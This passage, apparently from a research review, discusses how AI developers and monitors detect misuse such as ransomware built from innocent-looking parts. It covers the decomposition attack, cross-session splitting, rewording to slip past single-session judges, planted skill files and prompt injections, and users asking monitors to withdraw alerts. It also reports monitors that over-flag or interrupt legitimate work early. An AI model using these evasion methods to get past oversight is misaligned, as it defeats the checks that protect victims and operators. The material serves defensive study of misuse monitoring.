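Suppose that 50% of attackers and 40% of honest testers claim to have permission. The claim then multiplies the odds that a requester is an attacker by 1.25, so it slightly raises suspicion. Now suppose that 2% of attackers say they plan to extort somebody, and that one legitimate user in 10,000 types something similar, perhaps for a novel. That statement multiplies the odds by 200. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer might sensibly disregard a claim of good intent but act on an admission of bad intent. Anthropic's programme for vetted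 professionals bars any request with a stated malicious intent, at every level of access.

Refusing after an admission still provides little protection by itself, because the user can send the request again without the admission. That would have worked with the three models that Linder and colleagues tested. The admission is useful mainly if a person or system can connect it to the second request.

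### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to give neutral, factual answers when information has both harmful and legitimate uses, and to leave out detailed step-by-step instructions. This works better for explanations than for software. A model can describe how disk encryption works without giving a procedure, but leaving steps out of a function that encrypts a disk would break it, and a working function is more than a procedure because the user can run it.

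OpenAI's treatment of stated purpose directly contradicts the framework of Linder and colleagues. OpenAI instructs models to refuse when a user indicates an illicit aim, even if they would have given the same information in another context. For example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for a user who simply asks, but refuse if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. The formula is in any school textbook, so refusing does not keep the answer from the user. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

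OpenAI tells models that they should usually assume good intentions and comply if the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. It also tells them never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. A coding assistant that follows this second rule can't ask what a program is for before deciding whether to write it. This may matter little, since attackers have easily lied to models that did ask.

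OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company writes such rules down. A model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation, their intent or what will happen to the answer afterwards. Specific rules partly compensate for this by making answers to similar requests more consistent. They would not have removed the difference that Linder and colleagues observed in the three models, because under OpenAI's rules a malicious introduction should change the answer.

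Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document describing how Claude should think and behave, says that Claude usually can't verify who has written to it, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. Context can change the answer, and clear ill intent can be a reason to refuse something Claude would normally help with.

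This exercise has a simple arithmetic form. Let p be the share of senders who intend harm, B the average benefit of an answer to a legitimate sender, and H the average extra harm that an answer allows a harmful sender to do. Answering is better than refusing when

(1 − p) × B > p × H.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a routine to encrypt a folder, that the answer saves each honest user $10 of work, and that one sender is an extortionist. Encryption routines are easy to find elsewhere, so the extra harm from answering might be $500. The benefit is $9,990, which exceeds the harm, so the model should answer. If the 1,000 people ask instead for a program that encrypts files, removes the owner's backups and displays a ransom demand, a much larger share of them will be criminals, and the answer will help each criminal far more. The model should then refuse, even though a few of the senders are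 researchers who want to test a detector. The figures are again invented, and nobody knows p precisely, but the comparison shows how a developer can reasonably allow each function and refuse the combination.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds users instead of instructing the model. Many of its cybersecurity prohibitions apply only to acts "without authorization", such as bypassing security controls or looking for vulnerabilities in somebody else's system. The ban on creating malware and ransomware has no such qualification. The policy also has a general exemption for lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns, with the owner's authorisation, or within a programme that invites outside researchers to report flaws. Read literally, the exemption could cover a company that builds harmless imitation ransomware to test its own defences, but the Fable 5 classifiers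 would probably block the same work. Anthropic accepts that mismatch and notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. Its staff can consider evidence of authorisation when they review an account, whereas a classifier has to decide immediately from the text.

Criminal law also considers both a tool's design and the intent behind it. Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, countries agree to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access or damage to data. The person must also have acted without right and intended the program to be used for such an offence. The article expressly excludes tools made for authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A general encryption library would not meet the design requirement, and a penetration tester's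 tool would not meet the intent requirement. Courts can assess design and intent by calling witnesses and reading contracts, usually long after the event, while a model has only the request and a few seconds to judge it.

### When two people send the same request

Suppose a backup developer and an extortionist use the same words to ask for a function that encrypts a folder and deletes the unencrypted originals. Any rule based only on the request must give both of them the same answer, so the model either helps the extortionist or wrongly refuses the developer. More expert raters or a better decision tree would not change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

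Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early formal account of the problem. They defined a filter as a function f that receives a piece of text x, which may be a user's request or a model's output. If P is the set of texts that the developer permits, then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted substitute such as a refusal. The identity of the sender does not appear in the formula. If the developer and the extortionist send the same x, the filter returns the same result, whatever P contains.

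They then considered harmful wholes with permitted parts. Let w be a text that the developer forbids, such as a complete ransomware program. If e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ are components that the developer permits, and S is the structure that joins them, then

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

A user who knows S can obtain each component in a separate conversation, then assemble them into w where the filter can't check the result. The filter correctly passes every component because each belongs to P. Glukhov and colleagues used ransomware as their example. They also credited Isaac Asimov with an earlier version of the idea, a loophole in his laws of robotics that lets several robots poison a person by each doing something that looks innocent.

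Another argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's description whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set, unless the set is trivial. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Its relevance here is also limited, because even a perfect prediction of what an encryption routine will do would not show who will run it or on whose files.

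The argument about components also has practical limits, because the user must know how the parts fit together and which requests will produce them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies single letters of the alphabet. This gives the user no information, because anyone able to arrange the letters into a forbidden text must already have that text. How much a permitted component helps therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the components rather than in the assembly. For the UK-based ransomware seller who relied on Claude, the components were apparently the difficult part. In other cases the assembly may be harder, and a model that supplied only components would contribute less.

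Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a perfect filter. Linder and colleagues similarly call their own framework necessary but not sufficient. They say it could miss a campaign like GTG-1002, because raters might correctly rate each request's contribution to an attack as low, and the requests could still add up to most of an intrusion. They expect that rating sequences of requests would catch more of these attacks, though not all.

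## Judging a task as it unfolds

A monitor can compare each new request in a conversation with everything that came before it. Linder and colleagues expected this to catch more attacks split across requests than rating each request alone would. In one of the Cisco Talos logs, a model built a network-flooding tool and objected only after the user's nearly 2,000 televisions were revealed. That changed the evidence about how the tool would be used, though the tool itself was the same.

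In principle, a monitor could repeat the odds calculation for a stated purpose at every step, multiplying the odds of harm by how much more often that step occurs in harmful tasks than in legitimate ones. That ratio depends on what has already happened. Suppose the odds of harm start at 1 to 1,000 (all figures here are invented) and an encryption routine is twice as common in harmful tasks as in legitimate ones. The odds become 1 to 500. A function that deletes old backups might double them again, to 1 to 250. If the function deletes every backup, including last night's, that might be 50 times as likely in a harmful task, which would raise the odds to 1 to 5. If the user had said at the start that the machine was about to be scrapped, the deletion would be more likely in a legitimate task and the odds would rise less, although an attacker could say the same thing.

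Most monitors built on language models don't do this arithmetic. They read text and return a suspicion score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag.

### Three choices in building a monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what it sees, how often it judges and how it scores. The scoring choice that matters most here is whether the monitor rates the user's words or the agent's actions.

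A monitor may see only the latest message, the whole conversation, or a selection from it. One design that Pramod and colleagues tested, extract-and-evaluate, uses a model to pick out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is. A second call to the model scores the quotations without seeing the rest. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the state at any point reflects only the text up to that point, this monitor can score a task that is still running. It needs access to the model's internals, which an outside company using a commercial model usually lacks.

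A monitor may judge after every message, after each message from the agent, or only at the end. Frequent judging gives more chances to intervene but costs more. If a conversation has N messages of L tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), reading every message once takes N × L tokens. Re-reading the whole history after every message takes

L × N(N + 1) ÷ 2.

For 30 messages of 200 tokens, that is 93,000 tokens instead of 6,000.

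Suppose a user asks an agent to "get rid of the backups" and the agent deletes only the expired ones. A monitor would be rating an alarming request if it judged the user's words, but routine maintenance if it judged the agent's actions.

### Reading the user's requests in sequence

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the user's requests so far and estimates, after each one, the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The monitor stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold.

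Chen and colleagues built a dataset called DecomposedHarm to test it. The part about agents has 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones. They adapted these from an existing collection and divided them into requests that each look benign, and people checked the divisions. A harmful task has three to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

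Steinberg and Gal (2026) report in *MOSAIC-Bench* that the monitor's detection rate was about 93% on agent and image-generation tasks. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team compared ten models as monitors and found that a small model could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if its prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Chen and colleagues scored timing leniently. They counted a flag as correct if it came at or before the labelled request, so a monitor could get full credit for flagging a harmful task at its first request, even if that request was only for public information. Flags on harmless tasks counted against the monitor, so it couldn't succeed by flagging everything.

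Pramod and colleagues later tried the same prompts on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with some changes to the procedure. The plainest prompt caught 94% of harmful tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. With the prompts that included worked examples, Gemma gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless tasks, so no threshold could keep false positives within that limit. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemma slightly better at separating harmful tasks from harmless ones but multiplied the text it wrote by 49 to 80. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6, it multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and made the results slightly worse. The low overhead that Chen and colleagues reported therefore depends a good deal on the model and the prompt.

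### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues extended DecomposedHarm in October 2026 to measure when monitors flag a task, as well as whether they do. Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, in which Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of its tools:

- 1,165 transcripts of divided tasks, half of them harmless;
- 582 longer versions of the harmful tasks, with harmless requests mixed in;
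- 1,644 copies of harmful tasks in which the agent refuses partway through;
- 2,828 transcripts of prompt injection, an attack in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains a planted instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947.

The harm window is the stretch of a task from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. If E is the position of that first commitment, X is the position of the action that completes the goal, and t is the position of the monitor's first flag, then the flag is

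early if t < E, well timed if E ≤ t ≤ X, and late if t > X.

In one 72-message transcript about stealing a company's financial data, the window ran from message 25 to message 68. The median window for divided tasks was ten messages.

Another model, Claude Opus 5, labelled where most of these windows began. Under its instructions, an action was harmful if carrying it out would itself cause damage, unauthorised access or another irreversible bad outcome. Research in public sources, setting up neutral tools and unsent drafts did not count. The starting points are debatable, since a model from a different company labelled 40 of the transcripts and chose exactly the same starting message in 27.

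The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, made up of 14 prompted designs and three set-ups of ready-made safety classifiers. They allowed each one to flag at most 10% of harmless tasks, a limit that would permit many false alarms wherever misuse is rare. The table gives results for four designs running on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Harmful tasks caught | First flag inside the harm window | Inside the window, with the threshold fixed beforehand |
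|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The whole history | The intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The whole history | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotations from the history | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The timing figures in the first column are too favorable to the monitors, though the shares of harmful tasks caught change little when the threshold is fixed beforehand. For each figure in that column, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that put the most first flags inside the window, using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false positives. A company has to choose its threshold before the traffic arrives, so for the last column they fixed the threshold on a separate tenth of the harmless transcripts. This changed the ranking, with the monitor that read only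 one message at a time doing better on timing than the one that rated the same actions with the whole history in view.

Seeing the history of a task seems to help a monitor notice harm, but also to make it flag harmful tasks sooner. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor that rated actions against the whole history flagged 74% of harmful tasks too early and missed 4%. The single-message monitor flagged 44% too early and missed 22%. The whole-history monitor may be better for a company that can check early flags cheaply, but it could be worse for one that stops the agent at every flag.

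The best result on Qwen3.6 was 54% inside the window, so changing the model didn't remove the problem. The benchmark is also easier than real use in one respect, because nobody was adapting the requests to get past these monitors.

### Rating words or actions

Most of the gain from 17% to 43% comes from which messages the monitor judged, rather than from rating actions. The monitor that rated words scored every message, including the user's. It often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, which is one message outside the window. In practice, a flag on that request would prevent the harm just as well. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores for the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%.

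Rating an agent's actions instead of the words in its transcript helps more with prompt injection than with divided tasks. Every transcript in the prompt-injection part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, so a monitor that rates words finds something malicious whether or not the agent obeys. That monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a harmless one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Rating actions raised the figure to 98.5%. On divided tasks, the same change lowered it slightly, from 96.0% to 95.2%.

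The harm window is harder to apply to a coding assistant, which often only writes code. The window fits an agent that carries out an attack itself, as in the JADEPUFFER case. When an assistant supplies a program that somebody runs elsewhere, as Claude did for the UK-based ransomware seller, the encryption of a victim's files never appears in the conversation. Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts of divided tasks, and Pramod and colleagues left those out of the timing results. A monitor for a coding assistant must often judge a program before anyone has used it, when this benchmark would tend to class the work as preparation.

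### Early flags and legitimate preparation

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. With thresholds fixed beforehand, monitors of every main design flagged no more than 3% of harmful tasks late. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message too soon. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or profiling a private individual from public pages. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was wrong, and one was on a step with nothing harmful before it. Most of these early flags correctly identified a harmful task, so the timing results understate how well the monitors recognised misuse.

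Flagging a task early does more damage when legitimate tasks include the same preparation. Somebody building a backup product may ask for code that finds documents, encrypts them, runs at startup and deletes old archives. These requests could belong to a backup product or to ransomware until it is clear who will hold the key and which archives the program deletes. *Shadows in the Code* (2025) proposes instructions for AI developers that forbid software from deleting files after encrypting them, because ransomware typically does this. The rule is better than a ban on encryption because it applies to a combination of actions, but it would still stop a developer whose product replaces documents with encrypted copies at the owner's request.

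Pramod and colleagues describe their harmless transcripts as ordinary multi-step tasks. The 10% false-positive rate is an average over those tasks, and it could be much higher for people who write backup or security software.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models also tend to flag too early when no user means any harm. They simulated 1,139 tasks in which an agent drifts into an accident, such as deleting important files or overheating laboratory equipment, and asked 16 models to interrupt at the right moment. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of tasks and too late in 0.4%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, interrupted on time and named the right hazard in 41% of tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

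Some of these models were reacting to particular words. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions to the right period, compared with only 25 to 27 for each of the three open models. The researchers conclude that the commercial models follow events better without the alarming words. The result also implies that those words had caused many of Gemini's early interruptions. A monitor that reacts to words in this way could flag a file-syncing project simply because it contains many words like "encrypt" and "delete".

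Training can reduce the problem. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to judge each action before the agent carries it out. They used AI models to write new unsafe tasks and paired each one with a safe version that had the same goal and beginning but differed in one respect, such as a permission, the recipient of some data, or the source of a piece of information. The monitor also learned from its own false alarms by writing rules for when an apparent violation was harmless. The researchers kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms sampled for it and none of the real violations they tested it on.

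Gu and colleagues then tried the smaller of their two monitors on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe attempts at the same task. Before training, the underlying model judged both attempts correctly in 36% of pairs and flagged both in 55%. After training, it judged both correctly in 76% and flagged both in 17%.

| Monitor | Unsafe tasks not stopped in time | Safe tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
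| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

These results cover five existing collections of agent tasks. ShieldAgent, an older monitor, missed very few harmful tasks but flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5, which raised the fewest false alarms of the five monitors, still interrupted more than one safe task in ten.

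Ransomware also differs from backup software in whether it has permission and who receives the data. A monitor can learn to check for these differences, but only if the history contains evidence of them. If nothing in the history shows who will receive an encryption key, better training won't enable the monitor to work it out.

Other researchers want monitors to flag a task before anything harmful happens. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor that predicted violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead, detecting 94.7% of them with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. In those experiments, every agent eventually broke a safety rule if left unsupervised, so a warning was likely to come true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) set a harder test, showing models only the innocent-looking steps before an openly unethical act. The models struggled to predict where the task was heading, and they did worse when they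 reasoned for longer. Early prediction may work for kinds of tasks in which agents tend to fail in the same way, but there is less reason to expect it to work against someone who has chosen each request because it looks ordinary.

### Flags after the agent refuses

A monitor sometimes flags a task in which the agent refuses to continue, so the harm never happens. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful transcripts, ending each copy with a refusal at a different point.

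In one set of copies, the agent refused at the point where it had originally made its first harmful commitment, so it had done nothing harmful. Monitors that rated actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies on most of the models tested, far above the 10% allowed for ordinary harmless tasks. The monitor that rated words against the whole history flagged 82–99% on nine of the ten models that ran it. It also scored the refusal itself high, usually between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a monitor checking for malicious intent treats a refusal that mentions fraud as further evidence of fraud.

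When the agent refused only at the final harmful step, the monitor that rated actions on Gemma flagged 83% of the copies, compared with 47% when the agent refused earliest. The additional flags were all justified, because they were for harmful things the agent had already done.

Whether the other flags are mistakes depends on what the company uses them for. A flag meant to halt the agent is useless if the agent has already stopped, but one that alerts the company to a user attempting fraud may be valuable, especially if that user could continue in a new session. But reviewers can read only so many flags, and reading those for tasks the agent refused leaves less time for tasks it completed.

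### Code that accumulates in a repository

A coding agent's work leaves a record outside the conversation, usually in a repository, a shared store that holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Developers often assign work through tickets, short descriptions of a feature to add or a fault to fix. If each ticket gets a new session, the agent doesn't remember the earlier tickets, but it can read the code written for them.

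Steinberg and Gal tested whether a series of routine tickets could lead agents to build a security hole. They wrote 199 series of three tickets for web applications. The imagined attacker can add tickets to a company's list of work, as a dishonest employee might, and never tells the agent about any harmful aim. The result is an exploitable weakness rather than ransomware, but the difficulty is the same because each ticket looks legitimate by itself.

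The researchers checked the outcome by attacking the finished application in an isolated environment. They kept a series only if the attack failed after the first and second tickets and succeeded after the third. This is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion or a model's rating because it shows what the combined code allows.

Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (GPT-5.3) of the series. Across all runs, the agents refused only twice. These figures aren't estimates of how often ordinary tickets create security holes, because Steinberg and Gal selected the 199 series from about 400 candidates partly because those series worked.

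When four of the models received each series as a single request, their rates of vulnerable code fell to between 0% and 20%. The two Claude models mostly refused, and the two OpenAI models mostly wrote a safer version. Steinberg and Gal attribute the drop to the work no longer being divided, but some of it may come from how obvious the aim was in the single request. They say that the request read like an ordinary ticket, yet in one refusal they print, the model objects that it "explicitly asks" for a vulnerability.

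To test whether the agents wrote exploitable code because they forgot the earlier tickets, the researchers kept all three tickets in one session. The agents still often wrote exploitable code. For the same four models, the rate fell by between 2 and 23 percentage points and remained far above the rate for single requests. Steinberg and Gal write that memory closed about half of the gap, but their figures for these four models imply between 4% and 35%.

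### What reviewers caught

Many companies have a person or a model review a change before it enters the main version of a program. Steinberg and Gal gave ten AI reviewers the combined change from all three tickets. The reviewers approved 25% of the vulnerable changes on average when told to review as a senior engineer would. They approved 16% when they had the entire codebase available.

Changing the instructions often helped more. The researchers told five reviewers to act as penetration testers and look for a working attack, and these reviewers approved between 3% and 18%. One of them, a small open version of Gemma 4, approved 60% under ordinary instructions but only 12% under the new ones. Each of its reviews cost about a tenth of a cent. It also rejected 28 of 608 changes that had already entered well-known open-source projects, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The rate ranged from zero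 in two projects to 12% in another.

These results may not hold against an attacker who expects a suspicious reviewer. Steinberg and Gal used reviewers with ordinary instructions to help choose their tickets, so none of the tickets had to get past reviewers given stricter instructions. A conventional scanning tool, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, flagged 44% of the vulnerable changes.

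The reviewers had an advantage over a monitor that scores requests as they arrive, because they saw the combined code. The stricter instructions also gave them a specific harm to look for. For ransomware, reviewers might similarly be instructed to check whether the finished program could leave an owner unable to recover files. Steinberg and Gal did not test such an instruction, and a reviewer would need information beyond the code to follow it.

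### Evidence in the rest of the project

An agent working in a repository can look for the surrounding material that a real product needs, while an assistant in a chat window usually sees only what the user pastes.

| What the agent can read | What would point to a legitimate backup product | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | It tells owners what the software does, where their key is and how to remove the program | Anyone can write it, and it need not match the code |
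| Tests | They encrypt sample files and check that the owner can recover them | They may use a different key arrangement from the released program |
| Restore function | Owners can run it with a key that they hold | Extortionists also need a way to restore files for victims who pay |
| Deployment targets, the machines on which the software will run | They match computers that the organisation manages | The user can change the list after the session ends |

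An agent can check some of these kinds of evidence more fully than others. It can only read a statement that customers keep their own keys, but it can run a restore function and see whether the files come back. Even a successful restore doesn't show who will control the key once the software is in use. Between the first attack and the second, JADEPUFFER's operator added a way to keep the key so they could sell it to victims.

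Reassuring evidence is strongest when a harmful user would struggle to produce it. A false description takes seconds to write. Working tests and a restore function used to be better evidence because they took effort, but a coding agent can now write those too. An attacker could ask the agent for them early in a project and rely on them later as reassurance.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes a model-testing collection of 1,995 requests that falsely present malicious code as part of penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. An attacker could make the same claim in a project's documentation, where it might look more official than in a chat. The attacker could also write a list of systems supposedly open to testing, identical to the one that Cisco Talos found in an apparently legitimate researcher's logs.

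A project can also contain instructions that the user doesn't know about. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers put a malicious skill file (a set of directions for an agent) into a repository and asked agents to set up a small web application. The request was deliberately harmless, so any malicious command the agent ran had to come from the file. This is another reason to rate the agent's actions, since a monitor that rated only the user's words would find nothing wrong.

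An agent can compare what a project asks for with what the task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rule files that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository, testing whether a coding task needs the permissions those files request. The same comparison would help with dual-use functions. Launching at startup makes sense for a file-syncing program, but deleting the operating system's recovery copies usually doesn't. An attacker can add any amount of reassuring material to the project, but the finished attack still needs its harmful functions, and the agent can find them in the code unless the attacker gets them in another session or from another tool.

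## Connecting requests across sessions

The model keeps nothing from a session after it ends, but the user keeps every answer and file. An attacker can therefore get one component on Monday and another on Thursday, and the model that writes the second has no record of the first. Reviewers of a shared repository can read the combined code, but Isak and Dressman (2026) point out in *Magnet* that no such shared record exists when an attacker takes each component away. The company that runs the model has to reconstruct the whole from its logs of separate sessions.

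Giving the model a memory doesn't solve this by itself. Some assistants already save notes about a user between sessions to personalise their answers, but these notes may omit what a monitor would need. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also warns that memory which persists between sessions gives attackers a new way to slip instructions to an agent. The alternative is stateful monitoring, in which a separate system keeps evidence from earlier requests or sessions and uses it to judge new ones.

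### What an attacker gains from separate sessions

Isak and Dressman gave nine models the same work in three ways. They put all the parts in one message, sent them as successive messages in one session, or gave each part to a new session. The goals were an incendiary device and a phishing kit, a set of materials for stealing passwords through fake messages and login pages. They ran each combination of model, goal and method 20 times, 1,080 runs in all. A run succeeded if the user obtained at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished product.

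The success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for several messages in one session and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions, which suggests that the models had more trouble recognising the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful increase in success rate. Neither goal was ransomware, and the 50% pass mark is a convention, so the order of the three rates matters more than their exact values.

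As in Steinberg and Gal's experiment with coding tickets, giving the models the history made them more careful, but they still often missed what the parts would do together.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker who controls only a weak model gains by splitting questions into parts for a stronger one. They selected 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and a safety-trained model refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When the weak model split each question and combined GPT-5's answers, the share rose to 45–51%, depending on the method. The gain was smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those when asked directly.

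Dividing questions that a model would answer made the results worse. But dividing a task is not suspicious in itself, because programmers routinely build software one part at a time.

### Four ways to keep evidence

Published designs differ mainly in what they store. Brown and colleagues use a buffer, a short list of each user's most suspicious requests. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a test collection called CSTM-Bench and a compressed memory that holds 50 fragments of past messages. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, search a bank of past requests for those that serve the same goal as a new one. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, keeps a capability inventory, a running list of the components a user has already obtained, and compares it with what known kinds of attack require.

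| Design | What it stores | How it combines the evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (Brown and colleagues) | Up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests | A model reads them together and judges the user | Large numbers of harmless requests cause more false alarms |
| Compressed memory (Azarafrooz) | The 50 fragments that stand out most | A model reads them together and judges the whole series of sessions | Rewording makes harmful fragments stand out less |
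| Retrieval (Liao and colleagues) | A bank of past requests | A model judges each new request alongside the past ones that seem to share its goal | Similar-looking requests with other goals displace the relevant ones |
| Capability inventory (Isak and Dressman) | The components each user has obtained | The system counts how many of an attack's components are on the list | It misses attacks that nobody has listed, and legitimate users may need the same components |

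### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The simplest kind of memory is a window containing a user's latest requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but that an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of the window.

Their buffer instead ranks all of a user's past requests by how suspicious each looks on its own, and keeps the top 30. A second model reads those requests, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. How much this helped depended on the second model. With Llama 3 70B, the chance of scoring a random harmful case above a random harmless one rose from 71% to 86%, but with a smaller classifier that the researchers had trained on such attacks, it rose only from 76% to 79%.

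Harmless requests no longer push harmful ones out of the buffer, but when the simulated attackers mixed in many of them, false positives rose significantly for every classifier tested. Another weakness is that the buffer admits each request based on that request's own score, so a component that looks entirely ordinary may never enter, however important it is to the whole.

Azarafrooz's memory system also keeps a selection, but it ranks fragments by how much they stand out from the rest. CSTM-Bench tests it on 26 simulated attacks and 28 harmless series of sessions. Half of the harmless series are ordinary work, and half resemble an attack in their overall pattern, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval. Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three views of each series.

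| What the model read | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work that resembled an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message from every session | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The perfect score in the top row shows that each original attack contained at least one session that looked bad by itself. Azarafrooz therefore had another model reword those sessions until the single-session judge passed them, with a limit of six attempts. The rewording kept concrete details such as file names and web addresses, which a monitor could in principle use to connect the sessions.

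After the rewording, the model that read the complete log missed six attacks that could still be recognized from a single session. The log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the model had room for the evidence but apparently overlooked it among the harmless messages. A company can't assume that a model will notice an attack just because the whole log fits in its context window.

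The selected fragments did best after rewording, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, 19 catches out of 26 is consistent with a true detection rate from 54% to 86%, and 13 out of 26 with one from 32% to 68%. The sessions are synthetic, and all the models come from one company. The rewording targeted the single-session judge, so an attacker who targeted the compressed memory might defeat it more often.

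The memory takes more compute than its size suggests, because when a fragment near the top of the list changes, the model has to reprocess everything after it. On average, only 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next.

Users can address messages to any monitor that reads their words. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker uses the final session to describe the earlier ones as an authorised security drill and ask the monitor to withdraw its alert. The benchmark counts a withdrawal as a missed attack, since the monitor has no way to confirm the story.

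### Finding requests that serve the same goal

Requests for the same project may share few words. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search for similar text would connect the battery question to other battery questions rather than to the motor question.

Liao and colleagues trained a small model to convert requests into vectors, so that requests from the same task have similar vectors. For each new request, the system retrieves the past requests whose vectors are closest to it in direction. A second model receives the new request and the retrieved ones, predicts the task they probably serve, and labels it harmful or harmless. They tested the system on DecomposedHarm, Chen and colleagues' collection of divided tasks.

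On average, the ten closest results contained 76.6% of the other requests from the same task, compared with 71.9% for a general-purpose model more than 25 times as large. When the researchers reworded the requests, the figures fell to 64.9% and 58.8%.

Retrieving more requests helped the second model recognise many more harmful cases. With Qwen3-8B in that role, the system recognised 52% of them with one retrieved request and 74% with five, while precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, stayed at about 91%. The researchers also bypassed the search and gave Qwen3-8B five requests known to come from the same task. Even then it recognised only 77%, so better retrieval alone would add little.

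A harder test hid the tasks among 50,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The top result came from the right task in 95.7% of searches. Adding requests from 24 competing tasks lowered this to 91.0%. Adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each search lowered it to 77.2%.

Interference affected searches for harmful tasks most. With both kinds of interference, the five retrieval models that Liao and colleagues compared ranked a request from the right task first in 51–62% of searches for harmful tasks, but in 88–96% for harmless ones. This matters for ransomware because a coding service presumably receives many similar requests about encryption, deletion and startup that have nothing to do with crime. The search could return a stranger's backup project instead of the attacker's other components. Liao and colleagues acknowledge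 that the system might then combine unrelated requests into an apparently harmful goal and block an innocent user.

### What the risk bound implies

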